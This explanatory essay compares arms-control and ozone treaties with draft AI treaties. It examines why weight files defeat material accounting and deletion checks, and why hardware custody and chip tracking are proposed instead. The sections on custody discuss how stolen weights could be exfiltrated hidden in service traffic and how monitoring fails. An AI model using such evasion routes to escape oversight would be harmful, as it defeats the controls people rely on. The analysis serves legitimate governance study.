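# Why arms-control and ozone treaties do not transfer directly to AI models, and what can be applied to hardware

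## How material-based treaties work and what AI drafts borrow

International treaties on weapons and pollutants mostly control physical materials, such as plutonium, nerve agents and refrigerant gases. Several proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) reuse their clauses for AI models, which are files of learned numbers called weights. A kilogram of plutonium takes up about 50 cubic centimetres, gives off radiation, and in practice comes only from a nuclear reactor and a plant that separates it chemically from spent fuel. If someone removes it from a vault, the vault holds a kilogram less, so an inspector can discover the theft by weighing what remains. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector cannot tell from examining it how many copies exist elsewhere.

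The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the proposal's fifteen articles. A sister version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), pairs its articles with the older agreements they are modelled on. Miotti's earlier and shorter *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

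### Three treaties and their common procedure

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, mainly aims to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. States that had already tested a weapon promised not to pass weapons on, the others promised not to acquire them, and all kept access to civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that the non-nuclear states keep their promise. Its checks, called safeguards, use accounting, inspection and surveillance to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

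The treaty now has 191 parties, but it was much weaker at first. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that France and China initially declined to join, as did several states with active weapons programmes. Exporters did not draw up a list of items that trigger safeguards until 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state declares which materials and facilities inspectors may examine, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had hidden work from it. An Additional Protocol followed that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. The AI drafts copy the system as it stood after some thirty years of fixes.

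The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) abolishes a whole class of weapons. It opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997, and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of stockpiles. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer was adopted in 1987 and took effect in 1989. Its parties phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other gases that destroy the ozone shielding the earth from ultraviolet light.

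The three regimes have different aims but follow much the same steps. The parties first define what they will control. Nuclear safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, which inspectors sort by isotope and measure by weight. The CWC has three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and a general clause covering any toxic chemical a state holds for use as a weapon. The Montreal Protocol lists gases and gives each a number for its power to destroy ozone, so officials can add up tonnes of different gases on one scale.

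Each state then declares what it has. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. Parties to the CWC report stockpiles and production facilities to the OPCW, and parties to the Montreal Protocol report each year the controlled substances they made, imported and exported.

Checking the declaration is largely bookkeeping with measurement behind it. For a nuclear plant, inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure at the end:

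unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

In nuclear material accounting, a discrepancy well above the measurement error is grounds for suspicion. Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspectors' visits. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. The OPCW sends inspectors to declared plants, and any party may request a "challenge inspection" of a site that another party has not declared. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate. Its secretariat works from national reports and calculates a country's consumption of a gas as production plus imports minus exports. Both this calculation and the nuclear one work because material that leaves one place has to turn up in another.

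Material-based treaties also restrict transfer and production. Under the NPT, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and no party may supply fissile material, or equipment specially made to produce it, to a non-nuclear state without safeguards. The CWC forbids any transfer of chemical weapons. Parties to the Montreal Protocol cut production on a timetable and do not trade the listed gases with non-parties.

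The last step is to destroy the item or phase it down. The CWC is the clearest case. Parties declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Developed countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons for most uses by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. The NPT is weaker because its nuclear-armed members promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Cuts in their arsenals came through separate treaties between Washington and Moscow.

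### Six conditions behind the procedure

Each of these steps assumes something about the item. The list below is an aid to analysis. No treaty contains it, and another analyst might divide it differently.

1. The item is conserved. People can move it or use it up, but they cannot duplicate it, so a shortage in the books means that some of it went somewhere.
2. Production is scarce. Few plants can make it, and a new plant takes years and money.
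3. The item leaves a physical trace, such as radiation, a chemical residue or a building of a recognisable kind.
4. Its definition is stable. Plutonium-239 will be the same isotope in fifty years and about as useful in a bomb.
5. Destruction is final. Once an operator has burned a tonne of nerve agent, its owner has to go back to a factory to replace it.
6. Use is rivalrous, meaning that one party's use or possession denies the item to others. The plutonium in one state's warhead is not available for another's.

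Conservation and rivalry overlap, but accountants depend on conservation and export controllers on rivalry. An accountant's books balance only if nothing multiplies, and a refusal to sell hurts a buyer only if the buyer has to get the item from the seller's stock.

The older treaties do not fully meet all six conditions. CWC parties had to add the Novichok nerve agents to their lists in 2019, after an attack with one in England the year before, and parties to the Montreal Protocol added a family of replacement gases in 2016 because those gases warm the climate. Plutonium measurements have errors, and a large plant can lose track of kilograms of it without any theft. These shortfalls are partial, and the parties handled them with amendments and better instruments. Whether the conditions are met also depends on the item being controlled, not on the wording of a clause, so the same clause can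 fail for an AI model and work for the chips that trained it.

### Weights, training and FLOP

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Code describes the structure of the chain, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A working model needs both code and weights, but arguments about theft and release are mostly about the weights because the code does nothing useful without them. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

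Training is any computation that sets or changes a model's weights. In the first large run, called pre-training, the computer takes a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training is any training after that run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Scher and colleagues' agreement defines all further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, which does not change the weights.

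Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. A common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a unit of text about the size of a short word. To make a prediction, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also requires working out corrections to the weights, which takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about two operations per weight for each token.

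DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, for example, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. One NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a single chip would have needed roughly a century. Developers instead run thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and the case for controlling hardware starts from their need for so many chips.

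A treaty would also have to define the FLOP, which it would not have to do for the kilogram. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Inspectors using these two definitions could record different totals for the same training run.

### What the drafts contain and where it comes from

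Under Miotti's text, the parties would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a computing threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's drafts. They would regulate systems above a second, lower threshold, report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, and negotiate in good faith to create an agency to enforce these rules. They would also review the main threshold every year, because algorithmic progress lets developers build dangerous systems with less computation.

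The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed and relies mostly on hardware. Its parties would stop the largest training runs and admit inspectors to medium-sized ones. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips to declared sites, track new chips from the factory to those sites, and let inspectors verify what the chips are doing. Other articles restrict research into more efficient methods, protect whistleblowers, and permit sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. The United States and China would form the first executive council and decide by consensus. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, a new international agency replaces this two-country council. The agency has a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and its three organs have the same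 names as those of the OPCW.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement emphasizes chips because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the hardware passes through a handful of companies. MIRI's researchers accept much of the objection to treating models like plutonium and have tried to design an agreement that avoids it.

Governments are far from agreeing to either text. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…*, 2026). They had also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side had explained how, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent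 oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

Some of the borrowing in the drafts is close to word for word.

| Clause | Older treaty | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an arms race | NPT, Article VI: parties "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race | Miotti, Article IX: parties "pursue in good faith negotiations" on ending an AI arms race |
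| Transfer | NPT, Articles I and III: no transfer of nuclear weapons; no supply of fissile material or special production equipment to non-nuclear states without safeguards | If Anyone Builds It, Article VI: no sale or transfer of AI chips or chip-making equipment unless the agency authorises and tracks it |
| Inspection on suspicion | CWC, Article IX: any party may request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory | If Anyone Builds It, Article X: any party may request one; the council approves it by majority, and the host grants access within 24 hours |

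How easily a transfer ban can be enforced depends heavily on what it covers. Miotti forbids the transfer of AI systems, so a customs officer or an inspector would have to stop a file. MIRI's drafts apply the same kind of prohibition to chips and the machines that make them, which have to be physically shipped.

A less visible change in the AI drafts makes inspections easier to block. In the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. In the sister draft, it goes ahead only if a majority votes for it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council approves inspections by consensus, which appears to let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services, which the agreement relies on heavily.

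The AI drafts also borrow their withdrawal clauses from earlier treaties. A party to the CWC may leave on 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Miotti keeps the formula and lengthens the notice to six months. *If Anyone Builds It* lengthens it to twelve and requires the departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving, a duty with no close precedent.

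The Montreal Protocol contributes the least of the three older treaties. The annotations of If Anyone Builds It cite it once, beside the article on gathering chips into declared sites, as an example of a treaty that led the US Congress to change domestic law (the Clean Air Act). They do not trace any control measure to it, but one of the draft's rules closely resembles a Montreal rule. The agency would normally refuse sales of AI chips to states outside the treaty, much as ozone parties refuse to trade the listed gases with outsiders. Most of the other precedents are agreements about counted military hardware: warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and missiles and warheads in the American-Soviet treaties of 1987 and 1991.

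Scher and colleagues treat these precedents only as evidence that states have been willing and able to adopt measures of that kind. They argue separately about whether such measures would work on AI. This caution is right, and it matters most where the new item lacks a property that made the old measure effective.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Treaty drafters are a small part of a larger group that looks to nuclear history for guidance on AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on this history. Hatz found them through keyword searches of two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, and through the works' reference lists. The works deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

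Critics of the analogy usually cite the same differences, and the researchers in the review mostly accept them. AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has a single use. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, software is hard to detect, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The IAEA is the most popular institutional model, but most of the studies that discuss it also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement in the nuclear field.

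Hatz's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others look for warnings in history. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to lock in the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement that freezes one country's advantage will look no fairer to its rivals. The comparison can also widen the range of ideas that people take seriously, since statesmen in the 1940s discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

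The finding should carry somewhat less weight because Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Anyone who wrote one had already decided that the comparison was worth making, and a sceptic who dismissed it briefly would not be in the sample. The defence also supports the analogy only as a source of ideas, which is not enough to justify reusing a treaty clause. A clause such as "pursue negotiations in good faith" can be applied to another technology by changing a noun, but a clause that orders a state to declare or destroy its stock depends on what the stock is.

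Several studies in the review reach the same conclusion as MIRI and focus on chips. Baker, who studied how nuclear arms control is verified, argued in 2023 that the difficulties for AI might be reduced to a level inspectors have handled before, provided that states concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues compared computing hardware with uranium and saw two limits to the parallel. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. The release of trained weights also has no direct nuclear counterpart, because a thief with raw uranium still has to enrich it and build a bomb, while someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product.

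## Counting and destroying items that can be copied

Material accountancy depends more directly on the conservation of matter than any other check in nuclear safeguards, and its arithmetic is simple enough to try on a model's weights.

### Balancing a nuclear account

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator of a nuclear plant divides it into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measeverything that enters, leaves or stays. Staff record each transfer across a boundary. From time to time they take a physical inventory, measuring all the nuclear material on hand, and subtract the result from the amount that should be there according to the records. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF). Inspectors check the operator's records by making their own measurements and comparing the records with the state's reports.

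The acceptable amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material's form. Fuel assemblies are separate objects that staff can count, so their MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. A plant that handles powders or solutions expects some MUF, because material sticks to pipes and instruments have errors. Inspectors there check whether measurement error could explain the discrepancy.

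They also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

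Suppose a small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 95 kg. It should have 45 kg left. If staff measure 44.2 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when a plant of this kind closes its balance. For receipts of 100 kg, that is about 1 kg, so a gap of 0.8 kg is unremarkable. If staff measure 37 kg, MUF is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity and eight times the standard error. Inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not who took the plutonium or when.

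The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Operators can reduce the problem by closing the balance more often, and inspectors add seals and cameras. A thief could also stay within the error each year by taking only 0.8 kg annually from the small plant, and would have 8 kg after ten years. But independent random errors partly cancel, and over ten years they would add up to only about 3.2 kg (1 kg × √10), so the running total would look suspicious even though no single year did. Persistent errors, such as a scale that always reads high, do not cancel and make this test less reliable.

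Amounts of nuclear material also change, because reactors turn some uranium into plutonium and some isotopes decay in storage. The accounts have an entry for each process. New material has a physical cause that inspectors can measure. For example, operators record how much heat a reactor has produced, and inspectors can use this to estimate how much plutonium it has made.

### Gases and nerve agents

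The Montreal Protocol calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, without weighing what is left at the end. *Article 1*, published by the UN Environment Programme, defines production as the amount made, minus what the country destroys by approved methods and what it uses up as an ingredient of other chemicals. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of a gas, destroys 50 and turns 200 into other chemicals has a production of 750 tonnes. If it imports 100 tonnes and exports 300, its consumption is 550. Other countries count those 300 tonnes as imports, so across all countries the transfers cancel and total consumption equals total production.

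Chemical weapons inspectors track weapons until they are destroyed. The CWC's detailed rules (OPCW, *A. Declarations*) define destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons. States may not bury the weapons, dump them in water or burn them in open pits. Each state declares the weight of every chemical and the number and type of munitions at each store. Inspectors check this inventory, apply seals, and attach tags that reveal tampering. They receive at least four hours' notice before a shipment leaves for the destruction plant, and they verify its arrival. At the plant they monitor the process in person and with instruments, and they check the end product and the mutilation of the metal parts. By July 2023 the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

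That total covers only what states had declared. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. But the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria's declaration is still not accurate and complete, and that more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme. A team that went to Syria in May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, found undeclared munitions. They included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile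 purge* (2026). Even Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW, quoted in Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), doubts that the country will ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

Nuclear inspectors also missed some weapons programmes before the Additional Protocol. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), all of these programmes came to light or ended before producing a weapon, and the stronger inspection system that followed has had no known major failure.

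Hidden stock is therefore a problem for physical treaties as well as AI treaties. But Syria's 42 hidden bombs could not be copied, so destroying them left the country with 42 fewer.

### The same balance for weights

The nuclear method, applied to a model, would treat a data centre as the material balance area and each copy of the weights as an item, like a fuel assembly. Inspectors can identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if a single bit is altered. For example, a data centre might start the period with three copies and record no arrivals or departures, while an employee copies one of the files to a portable drive and takes the drive home. The table compares this theft with the loss of 8 kg from the plutonium plant.

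| | Plutonium plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40 kg | 3 copies |
| Recorded receipts | 100 kg | 0 |
| Recorded shipments | 95 kg | 0 |
| Stock expected from the books | 45 kg | 3 copies |
| Stock measured after the theft | 37 kg | 3 copies |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |

The data centre's balance is zero because copying added one file to the stock and the theft removed one, and neither event was recorded. A plutonium thief can only remove material, so nothing offsets the loss. Better instruments would not reveal the theft of the file, because the inspectors' count of three is correct.

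Counting does not catch slow theft of a model either. When someone steals nuclear material from a plant a little at a time, the shortages add up. But an employee could copy a model file in a hundred pieces over a year and reassemble it elsewhere, and the original would still be complete.

Copying a model is part of normal operation, which makes it hard for inspectors to record every copy the way nuclear accountants record the plutonium that a reactor makes. A company that serves a large model to many users loads a full copy into each of many groups of chips. It adds groups when demand rises and clears them when demand falls, so the number of copies may change many times a day. The only record is a log that the operator's own software keeps, and inspectors have nothing like a reactor's heat output to check it against.

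A file's hash is a weak substitute for a serial number. It confirms that a file on the register is the one the developer declared, but every exact copy has the same hash, so it cannot be used to count copies. Someone can also disguise a copy by changing one weight slightly, which gives the file a completely different hash but leaves the model working as well as before.

The ozone formula also miscounts exported models. Suppose country A develops a model and sends the file to country B. A's consumption is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and B's is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The total is one, as it would be for a tonne of gas, but both countries now have the model. If A sends the file to 100 countries, its consumption is −99 and the world total is still one, although 101 countries have a copy. Subtracting exports works only if the exporter no longer has what it shipped.

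A significant quantity is also hard to define for model weights. Nuclear accountants can tolerate an error of a few hundred grams because that is too little to make a bomb. For a model, the equivalent of the 8 kg significant quantity is one copy, from which its holder can make any number of others. An accounting system for weights would therefore have to detect every loss.

### What a copy costs

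A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives about the same size for the top open models. A link that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second can copy the model in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and a 10-gigabit link can do it in about 13 minutes. Two bytes per weight would double these times, and half a byte, which some compressed models use, would halve them. Copying such a model is therefore much faster than producing the first copy, which takes a large cluster weeks or months.

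This is the basis for the common claim that copying a model costs nothing, which is nearly true of the file itself. But running the model takes chips, which are rivalrous. At one byte per weight, the weights in this example would fill the memory of thirteen H100s, which cannot do other work while they run the model. A thief with one copy and enough chips to run a thousand instances can do far more with the model than a thief with a thousand copies and no chips. A count of files is therefore a poor measure of what a party can do, even when the count is right.

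A developer whose model is stolen still loses exclusive possession of it. That exclusivity may be worth billions of dollars to a company or give a government a decisive lead, so both have strong reasons to guard the file. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which is different from being rivalrous. A secret recipe is excludable but not rivalrous, and so are the weights of a closed model, which may exist only in encrypted storage in a few locked buildings.

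Although AI models are non-rival, a closed model may stay scarce for years. That scarcity depends on secrecy and security, and one failure can end it permanently because the leaked model can be copied indefinitely. By contrast, someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb, and the state still has the rest under guard.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Inspectors could apply most of the CWC's procedure for destroying a weapon to a drive. They could check the file's hash, watch an operator overwrite the drive, confirm that nothing readable remains, and have the drive shredded. The drive's destruction would be as irreversible as burning a nerve agent, but it would not show inspectors whether other drives hold copies of the file.

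Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that once other states know a model exists, its owner may have no feasible way to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Barnett adds that standard training practices make this harder. They create many copies, which even a sincere developer would have to find before deleting them. Developers save the weights at regular intervals so that they can restart training after a fault, and large runs often hold several full sets of weights in memory at once. After training, staff back up the finished model, send it to other data centres and make compressed versions, which are different files with almost the same abilities.

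Gradual disarmament would also achieve little with AI models. The CWC requires a state to destroy at least 1% of its most dangerous category of weapons within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. The stages are meant to build confidence early and to keep any party from being left exposed while others still have large stocks. Each stage leaves a state with fewer weapons, but a state that has deleted 99 of its 100 copies of a model has given up almost nothing, because it can restore them from the remaining copy within days.

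Whistleblowers and interviews may provide better evidence than inspecting drives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both as likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, including claims about AI models. The OPCW relies on such evidence in Syria, where its staff have interviewed former weapons experts and collected thousands of documents. An engineer who knows of a secret backup of a model could similarly expose it. Interviews are less useful for finding a copy stolen without the developer's knowledge, because the developer's staff cannot report it.

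Deletion can still be useful. If a developer holds the only copies of a dangerous model and deletes them all, the model is gone, and even an incomplete deletion leaves fewer copies for others to steal. But a treaty has to reassure a rival who assumes the worst, and the rival cannot tell whether the developer deleted every copy or kept one on a single drive.

### What custody of closed weights can show

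If inspectors cannot confirm that a model has been deleted, they might still be able to confirm that it has stayed in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes strong security that keeps the weights inside a data centre, combined with close monitoring of the data centre, as a promising way to monitor all use of a model. Inspectors could register the hashes of the weight files, control who can open the files, search people for drives as they leave, and measure the data leaving the building.

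The last measure is to limit outgoing bandwidth so that a file this large takes a long time to copy out. If the outgoing links carried no more than 1 megabit per second, the one-terabyte file would take about 93 days. A busy commercial service could not work within that limit, because a million simultaneous users, each receiving 50 tokens a second at roughly four bytes per token, need 1.6 gigabits per second of plain text. A thief who hid pieces of the weights in 1% of that traffic would have the whole model in under six days. Custody is therefore much easier for a model that few people use or that its owner has put into storage.

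Chips could supply further evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that would attest which model produced a given output from a given input. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might also make it possible to stop an operator from withholding a certificate. Inspectors could then confirm that the declared chips had run only the declared models. The certificates would not cover a copy running on an undeclared cluster.

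With all of these measures in place, inspectors could truthfully report that certain files had been on certain machines between two dates and that no large unexplained transfer had gone out over the links they watched, but not that there was no other copy. Someone might have made one before custody began, or taken one out by a route the inspectors did not know about. To prove that no other copy exists, inspectors would have to search every storage device in the world.

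Inspectors can set an upper limit on how much plutonium a state might be hiding, even though they cannot search the whole world. A reactor's operating history shows roughly how much plutonium it could have made, and if the state has declared nearly that much, little can be missing. A comparable history for an AI model can establish at most that a training run took place. It sets no upper limit on hidden copies, because the model from a single run can be copied any number of times.

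Custody is strongest if it starts before the training run. Inspectors who control the cluster from the first step know that the weights have never existed outside it, as long as their seals and monitors have worked. They have to account only for the time they were present, not for years of old backups. Barnett argues that governments should go further and prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing one afterwards is much harder. Both approaches require inspectors to know where the chips are before the model exists.

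## Defining the controlled item: physics or capability

Even inspectors who watch a cluster from the first step of training need a rule for which training runs are forbidden. The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties define what they control mostly by physical properties that a laboratory can measure. With AI, the concern is what a model can do, and nobody can measure that by examining the model's file.

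### How the older treaties fix their object

Under Article XX of the IAEA's Statute, special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and any material that contains one of these. Uranium counts as enriched if its proportion of those isotopes is higher than in nature, where uranium-235 makes up about 0.7%. An analyst with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates atoms by weight, can tell whether a sample qualifies without knowing who owns it or why. The definition also covers the fuel for most power reactors, which contains 3% to 5% uranium-235 and would need further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it.

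The three schedules of the CWC sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used in bulk to make plastics. Some entries cover a whole family of chemicals. The entry for sarin, for example, covers compounds with the same core and a side chain of up to ten carbon atoms, so a chemist cannot avoid the controls by adding one carbon.

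The Montreal Protocol rates ozone-depleting substances relative to the refrigerant CFC-11, which has a value of 1. Halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, has a value of 10, and the refrigerant HCFC-22 has a value of 0.055. Ten tonnes of the halon therefore count as 100 tonnes of CFC-11, and 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 5.5. These values measure an effect, the damage each substance does to the ozone layer. They work in a treaty because the effect depends on the molecule, so a tonne of HCFC-22 does the same damage whoever releases it.

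The contrast between old treaties about matter and new ones about ability is therefore too simple, and the CWC fits it worst. Its general clause makes any toxic chemical a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. This clause determines what is legal, while the treaty's schedules of listed chemicals mostly determine what inspectors routinely check. Chlorine is not on the schedules, since cities disinfect drinking water with it, but a state that fills a bomb with chlorine has a chemical weapon. Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons when the parties added them to the schedules in 2019. Listing them added duties to declare them and admit inspectors.

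Governments have also defined weapons by capability. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Engineers can estimate that distance from physical properties such as the missile's fuel, weight and engine, but the parties still disagreed. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond 500 km, Russia said the missile's range was 480 km, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

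Lists of physical items need interpretation too. In 1999 the IAEA's board considered neptunium and americium, from which a state could in principle make a bomb, and chose to monitor them under voluntary arrangements without adding them to the definition. In 2021 the parties to the CWC decided that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which settled a long dispute about the treaty's exception for law enforcement. In 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty added gases that do not deplete ozone, so they had to create a second scale for them, based on warming.

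### The draft definition of superintelligence

If Anyone Builds It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Its underlying definition of AI, adapted from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, is so broad that the drafters concede it may cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because the technology is a "moving target", and banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent another method and race ahead with it.

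The definition of superintelligence describes an event that has not happened, and the only conclusive test of whether a model meets it would be the catastrophe itself. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on circumstances outside it, such as how many chips it runs on, what equipment it can control and how well people have prepared their defences, so the same weights could meet the definition in one year and fail it in another. The harm a nerve agent does also depends on whether the victim has a gas mask, but chemists can measure the agent's toxicity without knowing that.

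The drafters do not ask inspectors to apply this definition. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but write that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They instead use computation as "an available proxy" and ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. Another clause links this limit to the definition by having the parties assume that a developer who works without authorisation and breaks the limits aims to build superintelligence.

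That presumption covers cases that a clause about purpose would miss. If Anyone Builds It cites the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for banning a weapon before anyone has deployed it. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so a laser that blinds by accident falls outside it. The drafters consider this too weak for AI because they fear that a company with no wish to harm anyone could build superintelligence without meaning to. The CWC's test of type and quantity would not help either. A factory with 500 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no customers would struggle to show a peaceful purpose, but a company with a very capable general model can truthfully cite its uses in medicine, programming and education.

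Like the CWC, the AI draft has a broad prohibition with measurable rules under it. An inspector who finds an unlisted chemical can still test whether it is toxic, so the CWC's broad clause can be enforced separately from its lists. Nobody can directly test the AI draft's broad clause, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the measurable rules. Capability matters only once a permitted training run is under way, when the agency's monitors may, at their discretion, order a pause if they see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

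The drafters are right about prediction for the danger they have in mind, though researchers can predict some test scores quite well. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on eight standard tests. On four of them the predictions were within 2 points. On the other four the average error was 6.9 points, and scores fluctuated even between neighbouring checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting how models perform as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Some methods work directly from computation or release date, and others first predict a general score and use it to predict the task result. All such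 forecasts need an existing test and a series of earlier models to extend, and no one has such a series for the ability to destroy humanity.

### Why capability makes a poor legal boundary

Two inspectors may get different results from the same AI model because the result depends on how they test it, whereas they should get nearly the same answer when they weigh the same plutonium. A model that fails a task may succeed with a different prompt, a search engine, a program for running code or more time. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 2% of its attempts, the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct solution. An inspector who runs the test once will probably see the model fail, but a criminal who runs the same weights 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of at least one success.

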